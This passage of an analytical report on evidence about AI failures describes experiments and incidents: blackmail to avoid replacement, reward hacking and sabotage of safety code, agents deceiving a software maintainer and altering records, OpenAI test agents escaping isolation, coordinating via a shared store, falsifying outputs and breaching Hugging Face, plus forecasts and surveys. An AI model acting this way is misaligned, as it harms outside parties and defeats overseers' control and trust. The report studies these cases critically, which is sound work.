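| Larger models, easy questions | It fell |
| Larger models, hardest questions | It stayed level or rose, with a lot of noise |
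| Larger models, mathematical task | It rose |
| A larger reasoning allowance set by the user | It fell slightly, except for Sonnet 4 |
| Averaging several answers | It fell |

The most consistent result is that longer reasoning goes with more incoherence. Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty alone might have produced this result. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median were considerably more incoherent than the shorter ones, though about as accurate.

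Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. But on the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, so the remaining errors were more scattered.

In the mathematical task, tiny models with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. The larger models reduced their bias much faster than their variance, which Hägele and colleagues interpret as learning the right objective before learning to pursue it reliably. This experiment comes closest to testing whether an AI becomes competent before it acquires the right aim, but its models are the least like anything a company would use.

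Averaging reduces incoherence because scattered errors partly cancel out. If the erratic system in the example averaged ten answers to each question, its variance would fall from 0.24 to 0.024 and its incoherence from 0.6 to about 0.13. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is often impractical for an agent whose actions are irreversible. An agent running a chemical plant, for example, can't repeat an irreversible action ten times and average the results.

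Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems may sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. In a blog post about the study, they give the example of an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### Whether the models or the questions explain the results

One commenter thought the main result was obvious. They argued that models make more mistakes on harder tasks, so the share of error that comes from mistakes will rise unless deliberate misbehaviour increases too. This doesn't quite follow, because the mistakes on harder tasks could have been consistent. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge may give the same wrong answer every time.

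*Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* makes a better objection, which is that a short argument may justify only one or two of the answers to a question, while a long one could make any of them look plausible. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the question, whichever model was answering. Comparing attempts at the same question does not rule this out.

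The cause matters little for predicting how models will fail on similar questions, but a great deal for predictions about power plants, where an operator's task does not come with four answers to argue for. A pattern that depends on how examiners write questions may not appear in that work.

The claims about size are weaker. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a contributor writing as RobertM notes that larger models in Google's Gemma 3 family were less incoherent than smaller ones on four of the five groups of questions, and only slightly more incoherent on the hardest group. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the study's three settings showed a robust link between intelligence and incoherence. But one of those two is the task with tiny models, and the other is a survey.

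Four of the survey's 15 participants listed 60 AI models, organisms, famous people and institutions. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked it by coherence. The more intelligent entries tended to rank as less coherent. A commenter suggested that this was largely because people think of coherence as wanting one simple thing, so a thermostat seems more coherent than Google. But Google is much more able to change the world, and an AI could likewise be dangerous while pursuing many goals at once.

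### What scattered answers say about dangerous aims

Bias on a test can come from ignorance, so it is a poor measure of misalignment. Someone who always says that Sydney is the capital of Australia is consistently wrong but has no sinister purpose. RobertM makes this point about the mathematical task, where the smaller models had more bias because they lacked ability, not because their goal was to reach the wrong point.

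Low bias is not necessarily reassuring either. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent even though it rarely makes mistakes. He asks why this should reassure anyone that the model won't pursue goals against his interests.

Sohl-Dickstein answered that it would still be a much better position to be in. If such a model pursued a goal it hadn't been trained to pursue, the goal would probably differ between copies and change over time. David Johnston, another commenter, suggested why this might be so. If AI systems became very competent before they acquired the right aims, their failures should be consistent, because a competent system with a wrong aim keeps choosing whatever serves that aim. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence against that danger. He thought a fair summary of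 the study would call it "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming.

The argument has two further weaknesses. First, a system that hides its aims during tests would not show a consistent tendency until it had a good opportunity to act. Sohl-Dickstein says that deceptive scheming would count as bias, since the system would consistently achieve an outcome people did not want. This is true once the scheme affects what researchers measure, but an AI that behaves well in every test has no measurable bias. Second, as another commenter pointed out, varied behaviour is sometimes the best strategy. A good poker player bluffs at random, and an observer who expected the same play every time would mistake the variation for confusion.

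Companies also have a reason to make agents more coherent, because customers want agents that can finish long projects. A comment on the 2023 essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argued that less coherent systems would lose to more coherent ones in the marketplace. Sohl-Dickstein answers that companies are trying to reduce total errors and have no direct interest in whether the remaining ones are consistent or scattered. He may be right, but fewer errors of both kinds would also make an agent with a badly chosen aim more dangerous.

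One of the study's authors conceded in a comment on RobertM's post that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. A more precise name would be "cross-sample error-consistency", meaning whether a model makes the same error on separate attempts. The study did not measure whether the errors within a single attempt fit together. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post, saying the team had written it too hastily, and they revised it. The revised post calls the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures instead of "evidence".

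Policymakers may not see these qualifications. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts that errors become more scattered on harder tasks but argues that regulators should not therefore worry less about misaligned goals. She is most concerned about a model that seems consistent and passes its checks while its outputs drift away from the facts. For example, a medical model might keep recommending a dose that doctors have since abandoned. The measure could detect this as bias only if someone had updated the answers in the test. Kinne has a commercial interest in the problem because she founded a company that sells a method for detecting such drift, but her point about tests still holds.

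### An accident comparison without a mechanism

Hägele and colleagues say they did not explore the mechanisms that make errors more incoherent, but they offer two general considerations. The first is that language models are not naturally optimisers (systems that steer everything towards one goal), so developers have to work hard to make them behave like them. The second is that variance tends to accumulate over a long series of actions unless something corrects it.

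Building optimisers is difficult, but so is building almost any useful property into an AI system. RobertM quotes an AI-written reply that the ability to write grammatical English is just as rare among all possible systems, yet language models have it. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said this was his point. Developers must work for every property, including the right aim, so the difficulty of building optimisers is no reason to expect scattered errors more than steady ones.

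Accumulation cannot explain the result by itself, because steady errors accumulate too. Suppose each step of a task adds a random error with a variance of 1 and a steady error of 0.1, always in the same direction. After ten steps, the variance is 10 and the squared bias is 1, so incoherence is about 0.91. After a thousand steps, the variance is 1,000, but the steady errors add up to 100, so the squared bias is 10,000 and incoherence is about 0.09. In this simple model, incoherence falls as tasks get longer, whereas in the experiments it rose. Either real models correct their steady errors or make very few of them, or something other than accumulation contributes to the result.

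*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) looks for the cause of failures more directly, by comparing repeated runs of the same tasks by 11 families of frontier models. Successful runs tended to use tools in a similar order. Failed runs by models that could do the task drifted gradually from this order, without one decisive early mistake. This drift is a mechanism for scattered failures, though that interpretation assumes that runs of the same task differ only by chance. It also suggests a barrier, since a company could monitor an agent and intervene when it begins to drift.

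*The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes that an agent may fail because it lost an early warning among thousands of later words, did not look for a warning that was easy to find, or has the wrong values. It suggests rerunning the failed cases with the warning placed just before the dangerous decision. If the agent then behaves well, it had lost the warning. If it behaves well only when prompted to ask for more information, it had not looked. Nobody has yet reported running this test on the study's data, but it would help explain the failures, which another measurement of scatter would not do.

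A complete explanation of why agents become confused would cover only the event that starts an accident. The nuclear plant operator distracted by poetry cannot cause a meltdown unless the automatic shutdown and emergency cooling also fail, and the distraction does not disable them. Perrow's theory of normal accidents suggests how several such failures might interact, but the experiments used test questions, without a plant, safety barriers or other machines, so they did not examine those interactions.

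*Agents of Chaos* (2026) comes closer to showing how a problem can grow. Its agents had memory, tools and several people to deal with, as agents in an office might. In one case, a person rejected each of an agent's remedies as insufficient, and the agent kept looking for a bigger one. The researchers suspect the agent's training to be helpful and to respond to distress made this possible. A mistake could grow in the same way in a more dangerous setting, but only as far as the agent's access allowed.

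Incoherence would also affect how large an accident could become. Suppose a thousand copies of an agent each have a 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, about ten fail. If they all fail on the same kind of input and all receive it that day, all thousand fail. Erratic errors are therefore less likely to cause a worldwide failure like CrowdStrike's. But they are harder to find in advance. A test of 1,000 runs has about a 90 per cent chance of missing a random failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs, yet that failure will happen about 100 times in a million uses.

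### Experiments that produced steadier misconduct

Hägele and colleagues make an important exception to their prediction for cases where developers reward the wrong behaviour in training. A more capable model may then pursue that behaviour more reliably, and bias would come to dominate its errors. They did not think this had happened much in the tasks they used. Other experiments have tried to create a conflict between what a model pursues and what people want.

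In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at fictional firms. In the best-known scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In a control version with no threat of replacement and no conflict over goals, none of the models resorted to blackmail.

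The comparison with the control version identifies conditions that cause the misconduct. But the researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to protect their position, and they put the compromising information where the models would find it. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can begin harmful action without anyone asking for it. It does not show how often real offices create such a conflict or whether the blackmail would achieve anything.

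*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) examines an earlier step, how a model might acquire bad aims. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing the intended task, for example by writing code that forces its tests to report success. The researchers, also at Anthropic, gave a model documents describing such tricks and then trained it on real programming tasks that they knew were vulnerable to them.

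At about the time the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help with code for a safety project, it tried to weaken the code in 12 per cent of runs. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses contained private reasoning about how to appear better than it was. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation but did not fully correct its behaviour as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting reduced the wider misconduct by 75 to 90 per cent.

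This study describes more of a mechanism than the work on incoherence does. A flaw in the reward leads to cheating, the cheating leads to broader misconduct, and the researchers could weaken the last step by changing one instruction. But the study covers only the beginning of a catastrophe's causal chain. The researchers supplied the cheating methods and chose the vulnerable tasks, and the weakened code protected nothing outside the experiment.

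### The UK institute's tests

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found evidence of misconduct by AI models in a test that wasn't designed to look for it. AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking skill, and seven models made 122 attempts to break into them. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions that models took on the real internet during 10 of those attempts. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single attempt.

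Mythos 5 made 43 of the 122 attempts and misbehaved in 9 of them, or 21 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in 1 of 35, or about 3 per cent. These rates are less certain than they look because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a Mythos agent, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

In the most serious case, the agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used several forms of deception to persuade the person in charge. When someone questioned the change, the agent altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI had never seen a clearer example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

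AISI concluded that the agent was trying to complete its task. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", after the genie that grants a wish in a way the wisher never intended. In some runs, faulty instructions had led the agent to believe no solution existed within the rules. But agents also broke the rules when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

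The setting encouraged the misconduct in other ways. AISI had given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' safety filters, and not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. OpenAI says the instructions did name the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of bounds. AISI cannot yet say when the agents understood they were dealing with real people.

AISI later tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a fully simulated environment, again without OpenAI's filters. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, without being asked, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install) on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

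The higher rate may partly reflect greater skill, because failed attempts do not count as completed attacks. It does not show that Astra behaves worse in general, since another tester found Astra much less likely than Sol to falsify data, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. Futurum also reports that Astra sometimes went outside its task despite explicit limits in the instructions, which makes a simple misunderstanding less likely. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra sometimes asked for permission and then continued without receiving it.

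### Erratic between runs, persistent within one

Researchers could apply the incoherence measure to these experiments by counting a run as a failure if the model misbehaved. If every run had the same chance of misbehavior, incoherence would be 1 minus that chance.

| Experiment and model | Runs with misconduct | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 0.04 |
| Simulated attacks, GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 0.71 |
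| UK incident, Mythos 5 | 21% | 0.79 |
| Weakened safety code, reward-hacking model | 12% | 0.88 |
| Simulated attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.94 |

By this measure Mythos 5 was quite incoherent, since it stayed within the rules in 34 of its 43 runs. Yet in its worst run, an agent pursued one goal through many steps and changed its methods when people resisted, which is very unlike an operator who gets distracted by poetry. A model can be unpredictable across runs and still persist once it starts misbehaving.

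This makes the industrial-accident comparison less useful than Hägele and colleagues suggest. As with an accident, nobody could say in advance which run would go wrong, but the comparison does not fit what happened next, because faulty equipment does not invent a false identity to get past an inspector. To compare the two explanations properly, researchers would need to measure how consistently an agent pursues a goal within a single long run, which the study of incoherence did not do.

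The UK incident also provides evidence about barriers. The agents reached real people because AISI had left the internet open and had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. A human reviewer then refused the harmful code, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Its investigation found that the incident caused no real-world harm, but AISI says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. The incident is therefore evidence of an initiating event and the failure of some barriers, but it did not escalate, so it provides no basis for estimating a large loss.

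Inconsistency between runs offers little protection to companies that run agents many times. If each run had Astra's 29.2 per cent chance of completing an attack, and the runs were independent, ten runs would have about a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one. The chance in ordinary use should be far lower, because the public version has its filters on and most customers do not ask it to break into networks. Nobody has measured how much lower. In a September 2026 update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that observing no failures in its own alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

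## What the 2026 incidents show

Tests can miss a failure that occurs only when several unusual conditions coincide. Such conditions arose at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents taking a hacking test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's technical report attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent agents, and messages that drew agents away from their work. Nobody had asked the agents to attack a real company. The surviving records show almost the entire causal chain.

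According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's report has 37 pages, and a separate analysis by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, has 91. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents that analysis. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning that agents wrote out before acting. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, so most of the evidence about failed safeguards comes from OpenAI, which built them.

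The transcripts were too long for three people to read, and the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis but says it might have missed one.

### What the agents were rewarded for

The hacking test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness. The agent must use that weakness to break in and retrieve a piece of text called a flag. OpenAI had turned off its safety filters for the test to measure the most its models could do.

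The test's creators had unintentionally made many of the tasks impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed when they began to cooperate. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join in the longer they were allowed to work.

Most of the agents ran a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Its training had also accidentally rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. It found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no setting for the time. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time. In a later review, OpenAI found that this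 kind of probing became more common during one training run.

MacDiarmid and colleagues supplied the cheating methods in their experiment on reward hacking, but OpenAI's agents discovered such methods during the company's own training. This makes the first link of the chain unusually well supported. However, OpenAI's evidence for it is mostly that several kinds of misconduct increased over the same period, and there was no comparison model that had never been rewarded for them.

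### Five chances to stop it

The agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they could install software from a shared internal store. In May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own, and the agents came to use the store as a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the store.

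People at OpenAI or Hugging Face noticed something wrong on at least five occasions:

| Date | What people noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | The activity continued into June |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network, and staff traced this to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
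| 5 July | The store had failed under the agents' heavy use, and staff found that agents had gained administrator access | Staff rebuilt the store, fixed the flaw and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff stopped the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

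The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, so the first three warnings came early enough for OpenAI to prevent it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand its significance in early July. The company fixed the flaw the agents had used, but the agents still had the habits that had led them to look for flaws, and by 8 July they had used the rebuilt store to reach the internet again.

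OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and away from the internet, but both barriers depended on the same store. Once agents could misuse the store, they could get past both. Treating the barriers as independent in a fault tree would have been the same mistake the power company made when it overlooked its agent's access to the current limiter.

### How 700 agents came to take part

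On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task asked for help through the rebuilt store. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, the agents took less than four hours to develop a way of cheating on any task in the test. They had worked out how the test generated its flags.

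The agents could have submitted these flags and passed. But they had read the published paper about the test and believed that a scorer would check how each agent had obtained its flag. They spent several days trying to deceive such a scorer, though OpenAI was not using one, and this effort led to the attack on Hugging Face.

An agent with a large computing budget took over much of the coordination and gave work to hundreds of others. On 10 July, another agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. The next morning, it got Hugging Face's servers to reveal private files and shared the news. That day, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

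METR analysed the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most had several motives. Ninety-seven joined to get information about the scorer or access to it, 89 to get solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 to help other agents. Some agents ended their own runs early to gather information for the rest.

OpenAI and METR disagree somewhat about the main motive. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online. METR thinks most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked, though it admits that the motives are often hard to separate. The difference matters because an agent that wants an answer can stop when it finds one, while an agent that wants to fool a scorer has a reason to hide what it has done. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained command results that agents had deliberately falsified. All the cases of this that METR found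 were small tests of the technique. The agents seemed to be planning to deceive the scorer, and METR found only weak and rare signs that they wanted to deceive people.

A small share of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but most of those that had spent hours on the message board did. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of those, or 58 per cent, joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were at least 20,000, no more than 6 per cent used the board and no more than 3.5 per cent joined the attack. METR identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90 per cent of them took part.

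Experiments on single agents could not have revealed this mechanism for escalation. One agent's discovery became an opportunity for hundreds of others, and their participation seems to have made joining look acceptable. An agent that recognised the attack as outside its task reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another agent refused to take part. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to private data, a second vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first complied. Such restraint was rare, and although a handful of agents considered alerting a human, none did.

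### What limited the harm

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrator access in several parts of the company's systems. The breach was serious for the company and its users, but far from a catastrophe.

The incident ended partly by chance. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR does not know why, but it suspects that some outside process killed them, since they had not discussed running out of computing budget. By the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, much of the activity had already died down.

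The damage was also limited because the agents were seeking information and had little reason to destroy anything. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, said the agent his team tracked "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. One agent had credentials that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but it decided against doing so because of the ethical risk.

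A company could not rely on either of these limits next time. A different task might give agents a reason to delete files, and nobody can count on another unexplained shutdown. In a second wave on 19 July, agents running another of OpenAI's internal models found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the store, without needing the original agents to still be running.

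OpenAI has since added monitoring that reads agents' reasoning, which it says would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But an alert did reach staff on 27 June, and they let the test continue. The more important change may be a new rule that staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI reports that its agents became over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when it gave them the instructions and software that its customers use. This is encouraging, though the company measured it after the event, on the same kind of test.

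### Negligence, misalignment or a warning

Vishal Misra and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade both blamed the security around the agents, and good evidence supports them. "No security engineer would ever let that system run," Misra said, according to Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*. OpenAI had given many agents the same password, let some of them work for days on impossible tasks, and kept a test running after tracing suspicious activity to it. Guerrero-Saade's charge of negligence is more credible because he sits on an OpenAI advisory council.

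But poor security is only part of the explanation. The agents found several previously unknown flaws in the store's software, which takes considerable skill. A more careful company would probably have stopped them in June, but its agents would still have tried to get out.

OpenAI's own findings also largely support Misra's point that the agents' training had rewarded cheating, probing and improvised communication. This explains where the behaviour came from, but OpenAI did not intend any of it. A company can unintentionally reward bad behaviour in training and then get that behaviour, which is one of the main ways researchers expect misalignment to arise.

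Under Shah and colleagues' scheme, the attack was misalignment rather than a mistake, because many of the agents wrote that it was outside their task but carried on. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes the actions as misaligned with the agents' assigned goals. The misalignment was limited, since the agents were trying to pass a test or help others pass it, and the transcripts contain no sign of a plan to gain power for its own sake. The attack was also an accident under the broad 2016 definition, because neither OpenAI nor anyone else intended the harm. The best short description is probably an accident caused by misalignment and made possible by poor security.

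The evidence for a structural explanation is weaker. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over the store, perhaps because it was competing with other companies. But neither report traces the decision to competitive pressure, whereas the investigation of the Uber crash did so for the disabled brake. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test also points to individual decisions, because this particular attack might never have happened if the on-call staff had stopped the test on 27 June and somebody had investigated the message board. Separately, it appears that another company would soon have had a similar attack.

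Amodei treated the incident as a warning that a stronger swarm might seize much of the internet. The incident shows that agents can leave their task, break into a well-defended company and organise themselves on a large scale, but it provides much less support for the later steps in his scenario. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers and stopped when their runs ended. They did not have to find computing power elsewhere or survive a determined attempt to remove them, so their success is little evidence of whether a swarm could do either.

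Hinton's comparison with Three Mile Island fits in several ways. In both cases, staff misunderstood what was happening, the direct harm was modest and the event alarmed the public. But the containment at Three Mile Island held, whereas OpenAI's failed. The harm from the July attack stayed small because of what the agents happened to be trying to do, an unexplained shutdown and the defenders at another company. The comparison makes the July incident sound somewhat more reassuring than it was.

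The attack was not a normal accident in Perrow's strict sense, either. Small faults interacted in a way nobody had foreseen, but better management could have prevented it, since OpenAI's first warning came more than six weeks earlier. The long delay resembles the drift towards accepting danger that Barkett and colleagues describe.

### Other companies' break-ins

Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that three of its models had hacked into three outside organisations during testing. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press report, names the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Meta disclosed a similar case in early August.

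Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, adds that the tests were misconfigured and that the breaches went back to April. In one breach, a harmful software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. These cases fit the charge of negligence more closely than OpenAI's does, because the people running the tests made an error before the agents acted. But it is still unclear why the agents attacked real targets once they could reach them, as some agents did in the UK institute's tests.

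Together, these cases make it hard to dismiss the Hugging Face attack as one company's bad luck. But they also share features that most uses of AI lack. The agents were skilled at hacking and were taking security tests, and in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases people had disabled some of the guardrails. The cases are therefore good evidence that such tests are dangerous to run, but much weaker evidence about an agent that books flights or manages a warehouse.

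### What a count of incidents can show

Several organisations collect reports of AI failures. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. The public AI Incident Database covers a much wider range of harm and draws largely on news reports.

Such collections show that a type of failure has happened and help readers compare how it happened in different places. They cannot show how often it happens, because nobody knows how many times agents ran without incident. Forty-four failures would be alarming in a thousand runs but very few in a billion. Counting incidents also gives a faked test result the same weight as an attack by 700 agents.

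Reporting distorts the totals in both directions. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more misconduct than a careless one, and may look worse as a result. Journalists prefer dramatic cases, and victims may not know that an AI system was responsible. Disclosure dates can also make incidents seem more sudden than they were. Three companies disclosed break-ins within a few weeks, but Anthropic's breaches had begun in April and OpenAI's agents had been misusing the store since May.

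METR acknowledges another source of bias, which is that it depends on good relations with AI companies and doesn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators in. It says these concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. This would help, especially if companies also published the number of runs.

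Even a perfect record of small incidents would be weak evidence about very large ones. Suppose METR's 44 incidents, none of which became a catastrophe, were a random sample, and each had the same chance of becoming one. If that chance were 6.6 per cent, there would still be a 5 per cent probability of seeing no catastrophe in 44 incidents, so these incidents are not enough to rule out a chance that high with confidence. They also give no reason to think the chance is above zero. The real uncertainty is greater because the sample is not random and the agents are changing quickly.

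The causal details are more informative than the total number of incidents. Other companies that know both of OpenAI's barriers depended on one store can look for the same dependency in their own systems, whether the collection contains 44 incidents or 4,000.

### Four outages and a theory about superintelligence

The opposite problem arose in November 2026, when several large systems failed and a senior American official suggested that AI was responsible. Microsoft had an outage on Thursday 12 November. The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights across the United States for nearly five hours. The following Monday, customers of JPMorgan Chase and other banks had trouble with payments, and United Airlines' systems failed.

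That evening, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that an unnamed technology expert had blamed "SI", or superintelligence. The theory was that AI programs that write and repair their own code had made changes that spread through older systems and overwhelmed them. "When you change one thing in a house, everything else starts changing," Mullin said, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026).

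The reported causes are more ordinary. Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026), which draws on Reuters, reports that the FAA investigation has focused on a contractor's installation of a router at a radio facility in Arkansas. The installation led to about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which overloaded a government communications system. This disrupted radio and radar at 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft between airports, and airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026), Microsoft blamed a lack of network capacity and said that AI agents were not involved. JPMorgan told Townhall that a software bug had affected other banks' transactions with Chase (*Markwayne Mullin Addresses Fears of a Cyberattack*, 2026).

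Mullin's theory gives investigators nothing to check, because it specifies no program, no code change and no time when the change happened. It sounds like a mechanism because it has a first event and a way for the trouble to spread. The account of the router includes a place, a contractor, a rate of connection attempts and the centres affected. It is still incomplete, since investigators had not yet established why the installation caused an overload, and the router's manufacturer said that its equipment was working as configured. This gap is a reason to keep investigating, but it does not make AI a likely explanation.

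Mullin said the theory made sense to him because he was 98 per cent certain that the outages were not a cyberattack. That doesn't follow. If someone initially gave a cyberattack a 30 per cent chance of being the cause, an ordinary fault 68 per cent and AI 2 per cent, ruling out the attack would raise AI to about 3 per cent and an ordinary fault to about 97 per cent. Mullin also said that the government's cybersecurity agency considered the outages unrelated, which removes the main reason to look for a single cause.

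Townhall found the theory "especially convincing" because the FAA had expanded an AI system called SMART three days before the flights stopped. SMART combines information about weather, flight paths and staffing. The New Republic's *Markwayne Mullin’s Strategy for FAA Mess Is to Push Wild Theories* notes the same timing but reports that senior officials denied any connection. Large organisations change their software constantly, so after almost any failure someone can find a recent change that involved AI. To show a connection, an investigator would need evidence that SMART sent something to the communications network or altered it.

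AI may still have played some part in one of the outages. For example, an AI system could have written the faulty code behind what JPMorgan called a "software bug". But nobody has offered evidence that it did, and a bug in AI-written code would be very different from a superintelligence overwhelming the country's computers.

The FAA failure came ten days after The Guardian published Hinton's forecast. Without a threshold for what would fulfill it, anyone who accepted Mullin's theory could claim that the forecast had already begun to come true. If the government made the same mistake and restricted AI in response, the next router installation could still ground the country's aircraft.

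## What forecasts and surveys can add

Others besides Hinton expect a disaster soon. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios on 9 October, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately planning for the backlash after an AI catastrophe. The event they anticipate is most likely a large cyberattack that disrupts banks, the internet or utilities. Many industry insiders told Axios that a major event would happen within 6 to 12 months, or between April and October 2027.

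An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's exercises cover a range of scenarios and that these "are not treated as inevitable". That is fair, since a hospital can practise for a chemical spill without expecting one. But Curi also reports that many leading researchers and executives consider a major incident inevitable.

Insiders are worth listening to because they may know what unreleased models can do. But Axios does not name them or say how many people it asked or how many disagreed. Twenty worried people out of 25 would be much stronger evidence than 20 out of 500. Their opinions may not be independent either. Amodei had given the same period of 6 to 12 months four weeks earlier, and an insider repeating his estimate would add nothing to it. The companies also want to influence the laws politicians would turn to after a disaster, so some insiders have a reason to make a disaster sound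 likely.

The forecast became more specific as other people repeated it. Curi described the cyberattack and the insiders' "major event" separately, without saying that the insiders all had the same event in mind. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* combined the two into a claim that many insiders expect an attack on banks, the internet or utilities within a year.

Some insiders give their names, so other people can question them about their reasons. Palisade Research has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about a half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10 per cent or more. However, Palisade found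 the interviewees through its own contacts and admits they are not a representative sample.

### A median of 10 per cent

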